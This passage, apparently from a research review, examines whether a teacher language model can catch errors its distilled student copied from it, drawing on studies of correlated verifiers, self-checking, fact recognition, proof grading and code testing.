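where *f* is the false acceptance rate. If half the answers are right and the verifier accepts all of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the odds rise from 1 to 3.3, so 76.9% of accepted answers are right. A second acceptance multiplies the odds by 3.3 again and gives 91.7%. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's, given whether the answer is right. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter which wrong answer the generator gave.

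Copied errors violate the assumption. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance, so some wrong answers fail almost every time and others pass almost every time. The average acceptance rate is still 30%, and the first verdict is as informative as before. But the errors that pass the first check are mostly those the verifier tends to accept, so each further verdict removes a smaller share of them. In Han's example, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

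| Acceptances required | Accepted answers that are right, if verdicts are independent | The same, if verdicts are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five acceptances, the share of wrong answers is about 20 times what the independent calculation predicts. The figures come from the formula and from simulated data, since Han had not yet measured any real verifier. They also assume the verifier never rejects a right answer. In a second example, the verifier accepts right answers 67% of the time on average. The share of accepted answers that are right then peaks at 78.7% with five acceptances and falls to 62% with twenty. In this example, wrong answers that pass almost every time are more common than right answers that do, so extra checks eventually remove right answers faster than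 wrong ones.

The worst case is a set of errors that the verifier never catches. Gutiérrez writes the error rate that remains after several critics have reviewed an answer as

remaining error rate = α × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)ᵐ]

where α is the original error rate, *c* is the share of errors in the critics' common blind spot, *d* is the chance that one critic catches any other error, and *m* is the number of critics. The formula assumes that the critics are otherwise independent and that somebody removes or repairs whatever they flag. Suppose 10% of a student's answers are wrong, 60% of those errors lie in the blind spot, and *d* is 0.9. One critic reduces the error rate to 6.4%. Three reduce it to just over 6.0%, and no number of them can push it below 6%. If *r* is zero, copied errors make up such a blind spot, and asking the teacher again does nothing about them.

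### What would refute the view

A teacher that reliably rejects wrong answers it often gives would be a counterexample to this view. This is possible in principle, since Razin and colleagues construct a model that scores the right answer above a wrong one it still gives 60% of the time.

The teachers that Li and colleagues trained to make particular errors made them on 8% to 78% of samples, so a useful test would measure how *r* changes with how often the teacher makes an error. An evaluator with an answer key could sample the teacher 20 times on each question, showing it only the question, and collect the wrong answers. The teacher would then judge each wrong answer in a fresh session, without the key and without being told that it had written the answer.

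If *r* stayed high for wrong answers that the teacher gives on 18 or 19 of the 20 samples, the strong form of the view, that *r* is near zero for such answers, would be false. If *r* also matched the rejection rate for errors that the teacher never makes, the weaker form, that copying reduces the protection, would be false too. The evaluator would also have to include right answers to similar questions, because the teacher might reject every answer to a hard question.

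Existing measurements mostly compare how well a model catches its own errors and other models' errors, which is evidence about the weaker form. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that verifiers checking answers to medical questions about images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own mathematical solutions. Neither result shows that *r* is near zero.

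*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a teacher does not necessarily accept an error it would make itself. The experiment cut off 85 wrong student solutions at several points, all on problems that the teacher usually solved, and had the teacher continue from each cut. As the student's text grew longer, the share of correct results fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. But when the teacher was asked to list errors in the same text without a reference answer, the share of its criticisms that were valid stayed about the same.

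So a teacher can follow an error while writing and still criticise it when asked. This is weaker evidence about copied errors than it first appears, because most of these wrong answers were the student's own, and the teacher rarely reached them when it started from the question alone. The researchers also measured how many of the teacher's criticisms were valid, not how many errors it missed. A teacher could make only valid criticisms and still say nothing about the mistakes it shares with its student.

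## Mathematics, logic and factual questions: checking compared with answering

Several groups have measured how well the same language models answer questions and judge answers to them, but they rarely used a teacher and its own student. The closest substitute is a model that checks its own answers, because it makes each mistake it is judging at least some of the time, as a teacher does with an error its student copied. Experiments in which a large model checks a smaller one show how useful a teacher's check might be if the student had copied nothing from it.

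### Base models that judge their own answers

Song and colleagues define the gap as the improvement from filtering. They tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training to follow instructions or reason at length. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each answer once. In some runs the judgement was the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In others the model explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

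The researchers used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The smallest models gained nothing from discarding the answers they rated badly, although some of their answers were right. Larger models did gain. When the models gave reasoning with their scores, the share of remaining errors they removed, called the relative gap, rose steadily with the amount of computation used in their original training. The plain improvement in accuracy showed no such trend.

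Qwen2 models of four sizes also judged one another's answers to GSM8K. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after filtering by reasoned scores. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model that answers | Judge: 0.5 | Judge: 1.5 | Judge: 7 | Judge: 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5 | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7 | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
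| 72 | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Song and colleagues compare the largest model to a teacher. Its checking added 21.6 points to the weakest model's accuracy, 5.3 to the 7-billion-parameter model's and 2.3 to its own. Checking therefore helps less as the student improves, so successful distillation would reduce its value. The experiment did not train the smaller models on the largest model's answers, so any loss from copying would add to this decline.

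Sudoku should favour checking more than word problems do. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. The three smaller Qwen2 models solved about 2% or fewer and gained nothing from checking. The largest solved 8.8%, which rose to 25.8% after filtering. The researchers suggest that most models' training data included examples of marked mathematics but not of marked Sudoku, and that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to make up for this.

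Checking barely changed accuracy on factual questions. On 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of short trivia questions, the Qwen2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers argue that answering such a question depends on having learned the fact, and that checking the answer gives the model little new information.

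They also trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers those models had accepted, then repeated the cycle. The improvement from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of finding at least one right answer among many samples also fell, perhaps because the models rejected right answers that they rarely gave. This is self-distillation with a filter, and the results suggest that a check loses its value once a model has trained on the answers that pass it.

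### Judges from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. Six were existing benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME (an invitational mathematics competition for American school students), CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They generated the other three: Sudoku, the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices, and 3SAT, in which the solver must assign true or false to several variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each judge reasoned before giving its verdict.

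Verifier gain, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy, was smallest when models judged their own answers. It was a little larger for answers from other models in the same family and largest for answers from other families. Models that answered more questions correctly also judged answers more accurately overall. But they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

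Self-checking helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models least. These models are trained in long reasoning, and Lu and colleagues suspected that they already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but a phrase search is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the model families also differ in other ways. If a reasoning model does check its work before answering, the mistakes left in its answers are mostly ones that its check missed. When a student copies those mistakes, its teacher is checking for errors that it has already missed once.

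Comparing base models with their post-trained versions supports this account. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking. The gain from checking other families' answers rose.

Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 models using software that converts text into lists of numbers, which lie close together when the texts are similar. The more alike a judge's solutions were to the solver's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. The gain also fell as likeness rose across families, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of likeness, the probability that the judge gives to the solver's text, showed the same pattern across families. These are correlations among models that nobody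 had deliberately made alike, so they do not establish what distillation would do. Still, distillation trains a student to write what its teacher would write, so this kind of likeness is probably harmful there too.

Some of the families are also closely related. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they are students in the sense used here, though their teacher was not among the judges. Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of the same model as different families. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore share much of their training, and the advantage of an unrelated judge may be larger than the averages show.

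The gains depended on the task as well as the pairing. AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku gave higher gains than MMLU, CSQA and GPQA, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Matrix multiplication also gave lower gains, since the obvious way to check a product is to work it out again. The AIME result is less certain because some models may have been trained on similar problems.

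Lu and colleagues connect the results for Sudoku and 3SAT with complexity theory, but their puzzles were too small for the theoretical contrast between solving and checking to explain much. The Sudoku grids had only 12 blanks, and the 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, which allows 256 combinations. In one example with six conditions, setting a single variable to "true" satisfies all of them. A simpler explanation for the results is that these questions include their own rules, so the judge does not have to rely on what it has learned.

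### Hard questions and strong solvers

*Variation in Verification* reports that judges detect the errors of stronger models less often. It also separates the effect of the question from the effect of the solver. Its 15 models each answered about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times per question. The study measured a question's difficulty by the average share of right answers across all the models. Most of the models date from 2024, and the largest open one had 72 billion parameters.

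Judges accepted more of the right answers as questions became easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers followed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies in the paper suggest that judges accept fewer right answers to hard questions partly because they solve the questions themselves, more often get the hard ones wrong, and then reject answers that disagree with their own.

Judges accepted right answers at about the same rate whether the solver was weak or strong, but they caught far fewer wrong answers from strong solvers. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the difference was not simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. A false acceptance rate of 32%, measured on a weak student,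 could therefore rise to 83% on a strong one even if the student had copied nothing from its teacher.

Checking helped weak-to-middling solvers most. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. The filter helped the strongest solvers little because it let most of their mistakes through.

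The paper measures judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose in step with the judge's own ability to answer. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning questions it fell below 50%. A teacher that answers more questions correctly than its student may therefore not be a better judge on questions that are hard for both.

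### Recalling a fact and recognising one

The flat result on Natural Questions seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since people often recognise a name they could not recall. Davidson and colleagues found the same asymmetry in language models, and their experiments show when it appears. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained eight models from four families on the sentences. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state the fact and, separately, to judge whether a right or a wrong version of it was true.

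In every model, recognition developed before recall, so for a while a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but could not name it. With more training the gap mostly closed, except in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, where it stayed open throughout. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in larger models. A teacher could therefore lose the ability to answer a question and still recognise the right answer from its student, which favours checking over answering.

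A different problem appeared when the researchers updated a fact by replacing the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences and continuing training. The models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A teacher in this state could accept an outdated answer from a student even though it would no longer give that answer itself. Sampling the teacher's answers would not reveal the weakness, and an evaluator would attribute the mistake to the student.

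Commercial models showed a similar pattern. The researchers tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Share prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least. The models could neither recall nor recognise the least-covered facts. They were better at recognising than recalling facts with somewhat more coverage, and did both well for well-covered facts. GPT 5.4 recalled the score of a 2013 basketball game half the time, but it accepted 80% of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Asking the models to reason for longer did not improve recall.

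Davidson and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within each family, and they list the medium and small models as distilled. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of facts.

| Model | Recalls the fact | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
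| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The conclusion that distillation widens the gap between recognition and recall needs some care, because a judge that guesses scores 50% on true and false statements combined. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap in its family, 39 points, but it accepted false statements more often (71%) than true ones (49%), and its recall was zero partly because it refused many of the questions. The smaller models were clearly worse at rejecting false statements. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted more true statements than Gemini 3.1 Pro but rejected fewer false ones. The smaller models also rarely recalled a fact that the largest model in their family had missed.

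These results are better evidence about recognition in general than about copied errors, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers. They shifted share prices by 2%, basketball scores by one to ten points and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20. If GPT 5.4 judged a student that was right 45% of the time, and rejected the student's mistakes as often as these altered figures, about 65% of the answers it accepted would be right, a verifier gain of 20 points. The result on Natural Questions, where models judged their own mistakes, gives reason to expect a much smaller gain for copied errors.

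Wrong answers that resemble something the model has learned were also harder to reject. When models checked answers about which song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, they rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held the same place a week earlier or later. An error the student copied from its teacher is likely to resemble something the teacher has learned.

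### Picking one answer out of several

A developer can also have the model answer several times and then choose one answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the selection gap, which is how far such a choice falls short of a perfect one, for two Llama 3 models that are now old. Llama 3.3 70B produced at least one right answer in 100 samples on 98.6% of 500 competition problems, but its most frequent answer was right on only 82.3%, a gap of 16.3 points. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 29.4 points. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gaps were 17.6 points for the 70B model and 32.5 points for the 8B model.

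A majority vote counts answers without checking them, so these gaps show how much a good judge could recover, not how well models judge. More than 30 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judged answers to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and were right only 43% to 62% of the time. When 20 or more of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but when they split evenly, they were right 48% of the time. Weighting the judges by estimated reliability raised accuracy on these questions to 72.1%. The method relies on judges that make different mistakes, which one teacher cannot provide alone.

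Newer models also have trouble choosing a correct answer from several samples. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested models from two families on 86 AIME problems, taking eight samples per problem. The smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of problems but selected one on only 41.9%. Majority voting did not fix this. Jain reports that the gap was wider for the stronger of the two models.

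These percentages correspond to 47 and 36 problems, so on 11 problems the model wrote a right answer but did not select it. Jain adds that the model recovered 36% of its "headroom". If headroom means the gap between the accuracy of a single answer and the 54.7% ceiling, then a single answer was right about 35% of the time, and self-selection raised accuracy by about 7 points and left about 13 unrecovered.

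Jain also tested outside judges on the 86 problems. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from the other family improved the selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points (two problems). These differences are too small to establish that an outside judge must be at least as capable as the solver, although they agree with what Song and colleagues found for Qwen2 on GSM8K. Other groups have yet to repeat the test on a larger set.

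### Written proofs

Most of these studies mark a solution right if its final answer is right, but a proof has to be right at every step, so a judge cannot check it just by comparing final answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write and judge proofs in university mathematics. Eleven models wrote proofs for 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The same models then judged 888 proofs, written by various models, that mathematicians had already marked valid or invalid. The table gives results for five of the eleven models.

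| Model | Proves undergraduate problems | Proves doctoral problems | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

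Models that were better at writing proofs were not necessarily better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many undergraduate problems as gpt-oss-120b, but the two performed almost identically as judges, and each accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. If half of a student's proofs were valid, about 61% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be valid, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 50% with no filtering.

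Judges also rejected proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues required a judge to locate the error and explain it as the mathematicians had, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 correctly rejected fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A teacher that rejects a copied error without identifying it still protects the user but gives the developer little help in correcting the student.

Two features of the test make the figures hard to generalise. The researchers dropped proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the scores probably understate how well models judge ordinary proofs. The proving scores came from a 35-billion-parameter model rather than a mathematician. The researchers trained this model on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, and a proof passed only if the model accepted it in all eight separate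 readings.

That automatic judge is itself evidence for the optimistic view. Before it was trained on expert labels, the model proved only 27% of the undergraduate problems and rejected 38.7% of invalid proofs. Afterwards it judged a held-out set of proofs substantially better than GPT-5.5 did. Training on expert labels, together with unanimous verdicts, can make a good judge out of a poor prover. But a teacher that checks its student without such labels does not get this benefit.

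Human graders still outperform models on proofs from school olympiads. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification. Two experts marked the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more heavily. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

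In a method called MABGrader, a model first writes a defence of every possible mark, then scores how fair each defence is over repeated rounds. This raised agreement with the experts by 26.4% over an earlier grading method, so part of the shortfall comes from how people use a model as a judge. A teacher asked for a single quick verdict may grade less accurately than it could. However, the test is small and people inserted the errors, so it does not show how a model grades the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

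### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the formulas. Rejecting a wrong answer that the student gives every time raises Lu and colleagues' verifier gain but not Song and colleagues' gap, which compares answers to the same question. Song and colleagues' near-zero result on Natural Questions therefore shows that models could not pick out their better answers to a question, but not whether they could tell which questions they had got wrong. Lu and colleagues' measure would count that ability, and they too found small gains on factual questions.

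The benefit of self-checking also depends on the model. Song and colleagues found that it grows with the size of the base model. Lu and colleagues found almost no benefit for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but larger gains for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are closer to the models Song and colleagues studied. These results are compatible if post-training teaches models to check their work while solving, as the phrase counts suggest. Jain found that newer models can still gain by choosing among their own answers. A model with eight answers may be able to compare them, which a teacher reviewing a single answer cannot do.

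The studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Models are best at catching facts altered by an experimenter and the mistakes of weaker or unrelated models. They are worst at catching their own mistakes and those of strong solvers, which most resemble the errors a good student copies from its teacher. The table sorts the results by task. In it, checking counts as better than answering if the answers that pass the check are clearly more accurate than the unfiltered ones, or if a model recognises right answers that it could not have given.

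| Task | Does checking beat answering? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a final answer | Yes, mostly when a larger or unrelated model judges. Reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers one at a time. | Song and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; *Variation in Verification*; Jain |
| Sudoku and 3SAT | Yes, if the model can carry out the check. Small base models could not. | Song and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
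| Matrix multiplication | Only a little, since checking mostly repeats the calculation. | Lu and colleagues |
| Short factual questions, model judges its own answers | No. Filtering changed accuracy by less than one point. | Song and colleagues |
| Short factual questions, someone else supplies the answer | Yes for facts with moderate coverage. For well-covered facts recall catches up, and for obscure ones both fail. | Davidson and colleagues |
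| Exam and common-sense questions | Only a little, since both need the same knowledge. | Lu and colleagues |
| Written proofs | It depends on the judge. The best models reject about 73% of invalid proofs, and others accept most of them. | Kong and colleagues; Ospanov and colleagues |

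## Code and the case for checks that use outside evidence

A third view is that the teacher's check is worth having when it uses evidence the teacher did not supply, such as the output of running a program, the result of substituting a value back into an equation, or the result from a formal proof checker.

The case for checks that use outside evidence owes much to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied "intrinsic" self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their reasoning this way, and sometimes their results got worse.

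Outside evidence can expose a mistake that a teacher and its student share. Suppose a teacher nearly always solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as x = 1 and x = 6, because it picks two numbers that multiply to 6 without checking that they add up to 5, and its student copies the mistake. If the teacher re-solves the equation, it will usually get the same wrong answer and accept the student's. But putting x = 1 back into the equation gives 1 − 5 + 6 = 2 instead of 0, so the answer fails however often the teacher makes the mistake. Substitution doesn't show whether there are other solutions, though, so a student that gives only x = 2 will still pass.

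Code is the best place to test the view, because developers can check a program in several ways that differ in how much the teacher contributes.

| Check | What the teacher supplies | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the program | The judgement of what the program does | The task description |
| Running it on the teacher's own tests | The inputs and the expected results | The program's actual results |
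| Running it on tests from somebody else | Nothing | The inputs, the expected results and the actual results |
| Formal proof | The proof, and often the statement to prove | A mechanical check of every step |

### Self-correction in newer models

More recent experiments on code give mixed results on self-correction. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had three Claude models each write 24 small Python functions, then reread and revise them without running anything. The share of correct functions fell from 38% to 25% for the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, which broke three functions and repaired none. It rose from 38% to 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and stayed at 54% for Opus 4.8. The fall and the rise were three functions each, so these results show only that rereading is unreliable.

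Telling a model to verify its work also does little by itself. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of building verification into coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands), using seven recent models. Instructions at the start and reminders during the work gave modest gains that varied by model, and they did not lead the models to write more text. The researchers found more support for an independent review of the finished work.

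*VeriHarness* (2026) uses the same model to produce and verify the work, but lets the verifier trace claims to their sources, recompute quantities and run code. It also gives the verifier short written "skills" that describe common failures and how to look for them. One skill is to check whether a growth rate in a financial report covers the years in its label. The model might not make this check unprompted, and the financial table then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's memory.

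### Judging code by reading it

To judge a program without running it, a model has to work out what the program does, as it also had to do when writing one. Older models were poor at this. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 accepted 46% of the correct Python functions and 35% of the wrong ones. If half of a student's functions were correct, filtering them with this judge would raise the correct share from 50% to about 57%.

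Newer models are better judges, but their accuracy depends heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench, an earlier set of comparisons between answers. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) used harder coding problems, and all the judges were substantially less accurate on them.

Judges also reject a lot of correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one, and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each program met its requirement. The models often rejected correct programs. Asking them to explain the verdict and propose a fix made them misjudge more often, apparently because it encouraged them to find faults. Jin and Chen propose using outside evidence by running the original program and the model's "fixed" version on the same tests, so that a needless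 fix does not count against the original.

Reading code can still help a model choose among several programs. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey, describes a judge called FLAMe that ranked ten programs per problem from an older model, CodeGen-16B. Choosing by its ranking raised accuracy from 21.2% to 31.1%. The survey also reports that general written criticism from such judges mostly did not help improve the code.

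Few studies compare writing and judging code in the same models. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does so for four models on 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own programs more accurately on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes, but most of its programs for the hardest problems were wrong, so rejecting nearly everything would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 was also more inclined to pass its own programs than those of QwQ-32B.

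### A misread task that passes its own tests

Running a program removes one source of error, because the teacher no longer has to predict what the program does. The teacher still needs to know what the program should do. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle, and finding a reliable one is an old problem in testing.

Suppose a developer wants a function that converts a number of seconds into hours, minutes and seconds, and leaves out any unit that is zero. The teacher misses the last condition and always writes all three units, and its student has copied this misreading. The teacher then writes four tests for the student's program.

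| Seconds | Student's program gives | Teacher expects | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,661 | 1h 1m 1s | 1h 1m 1s | 1h 1m 1s |
| 3,600 | 1h 0m 0s | 1h 0m 0s | 1h |
| 90 | 0h 1m 30s | 0h 1m 30s | 1m 30s |
| 45 | 0h 0m 45s | 0h 0m 45s | 45s |

The program passes every test, although three of its four results are wrong. If the student had written a correct program, it would have failed three tests, and the teacher would have sent it back for repair. Haeri and Ghelichi saw this happen with a similar function. Testers without the rule about zeros expected "1h 0m 0s" for an hour, and none of the programs was correct after repair, whereas all of them were correct when the testers had the rule.

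Now suppose the teacher understands the task, but it and its student both make the same mistake in their code. They forget to subtract the hours before counting the minutes, so the student's program turns 3,661 seconds into "1h 61m 1s". The teacher's test checks for "1h 1m 1s", so the program fails. A teacher that only read the program might miss the mistake, as it did when writing its own.

Running the program therefore protects against copied slips in the code much better than against copied misreadings of the task. Such slips seem to be common. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested explained the right approach to a problem more often than they wrote a working program for it, typically by up to 20 percentage points, and the gap was largest on problems of medium difficulty.

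### Tests that the model writes

Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiment measures how much depends on the tests' expected results. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts of eight small functions from short requests that left out some of the rules. Thirty had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the drafts, and the models repaired the drafts that failed. A separate set of tests, which no model saw, determined whether each final program was correct.

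| What the tester received | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| The request and advice to test invalid inputs and unusual cases | 18 | 60% |
| The request and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 | 100% |

Without any tests, 38% of the programs were correct, so tests based on the request alone did not help. The content of the rules mattered more than their format. A tester that received the same rules written as a paragraph caught 27 bugs, while one that planned its own tests without the rules caught two.

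More tests from the same model did not make up for the missing rules. Eight independent sets combined still caught far fewer bugs than tests based on the rules. In one case, three separately written sets all checked how a function that names spreadsheet columns handles the number 0, and all three wrongly expected an error. The teacher can repeat the same wrong guess across separate attempts, just as it can repeat other mistakes. On three tasks like this one, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests based on the rules.

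The result overstates what happens when a task description is complete. The requests deliberately left out the rules, so the testers mostly lacked information and had little chance to misread it. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, all 45 valid programs were correct, so the experiment gives no evidence about copied errors in reasoning.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied tasks with ordinary descriptions. Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept one faulty program per task and discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, since their faults were too easy to find. They then asked the same model to write tests under different conditions. A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

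The model found about 25% of the faults when it wrote tests from the task description alone, but only about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program. Showing the program to a model in a fresh session also cut the share of faults found, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Tests based on both the program and the task description found only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the program alone. Asking the model to reason first, or to question its own tests, did not reverse the drop.

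A teacher should therefore write its tests before it reads the student's program. This takes no extra work, and a copied error is the kind the teacher is most likely to find natural. But even in the better condition, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had removed the easy ones. The tests ran nearly all the lines of the programs, typically 95% or more, but running a faulty line doesn't reveal the fault if the test checks for the wrong result or uses an input that the fault doesn't affect.

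Zhang and colleagues provide a way to separate these two weaknesses by comparing official contest tests with two sets of tests from the models. In the first set, the model wrote both the inputs and the expected results, and its own programs passed these tests up to 40% more often than the official ones. In the second set, the model chose random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results, and the excess was at most 5%. So most of the leniency seems to come from the expected results, although the inputs also differed between the two sets. On some of the hardest problems, models accepted programs that failed the official tests. Still, the programs did not pass all of their own models' tests, so even these tests caught some errors.

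Models also have trouble choosing test inputs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave them programs that had failed on Codeforces, another contest site, and asked for an input on which each one went wrong. The models often could not find one, even when they had a correct program for comparison. Wrong expected results are also common in ordinary use. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found them in tests from all three assistants it examined. As *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out, a user who receives tests along with a program has to check whether the tests express what they wanted.

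### Tests from somebody else

When the people who set the task write the tests, a copied misreading doesn't affect the expected results, but there may still be too few tests. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) asked models for post-conditions, formal statements of what must be true of a program's result. The handwritten tests ran every branch of the programs, but automatically generated tests showed that 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 solutions that had passed were wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that taking expected results from a written description of the task helped tests detect more faults in model-written code, but not enough to make them reliable.

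Tests can also reject correct programs. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each problem is a fault that users reported in an open-source project, and a program passes if it satisfies the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Three experts had screened each problem for unfair tests, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited.

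At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that were not in the task description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so any solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered extra requirements. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, which misses a root of an equation, but its tests also cover two other faults that the developers fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other problems.

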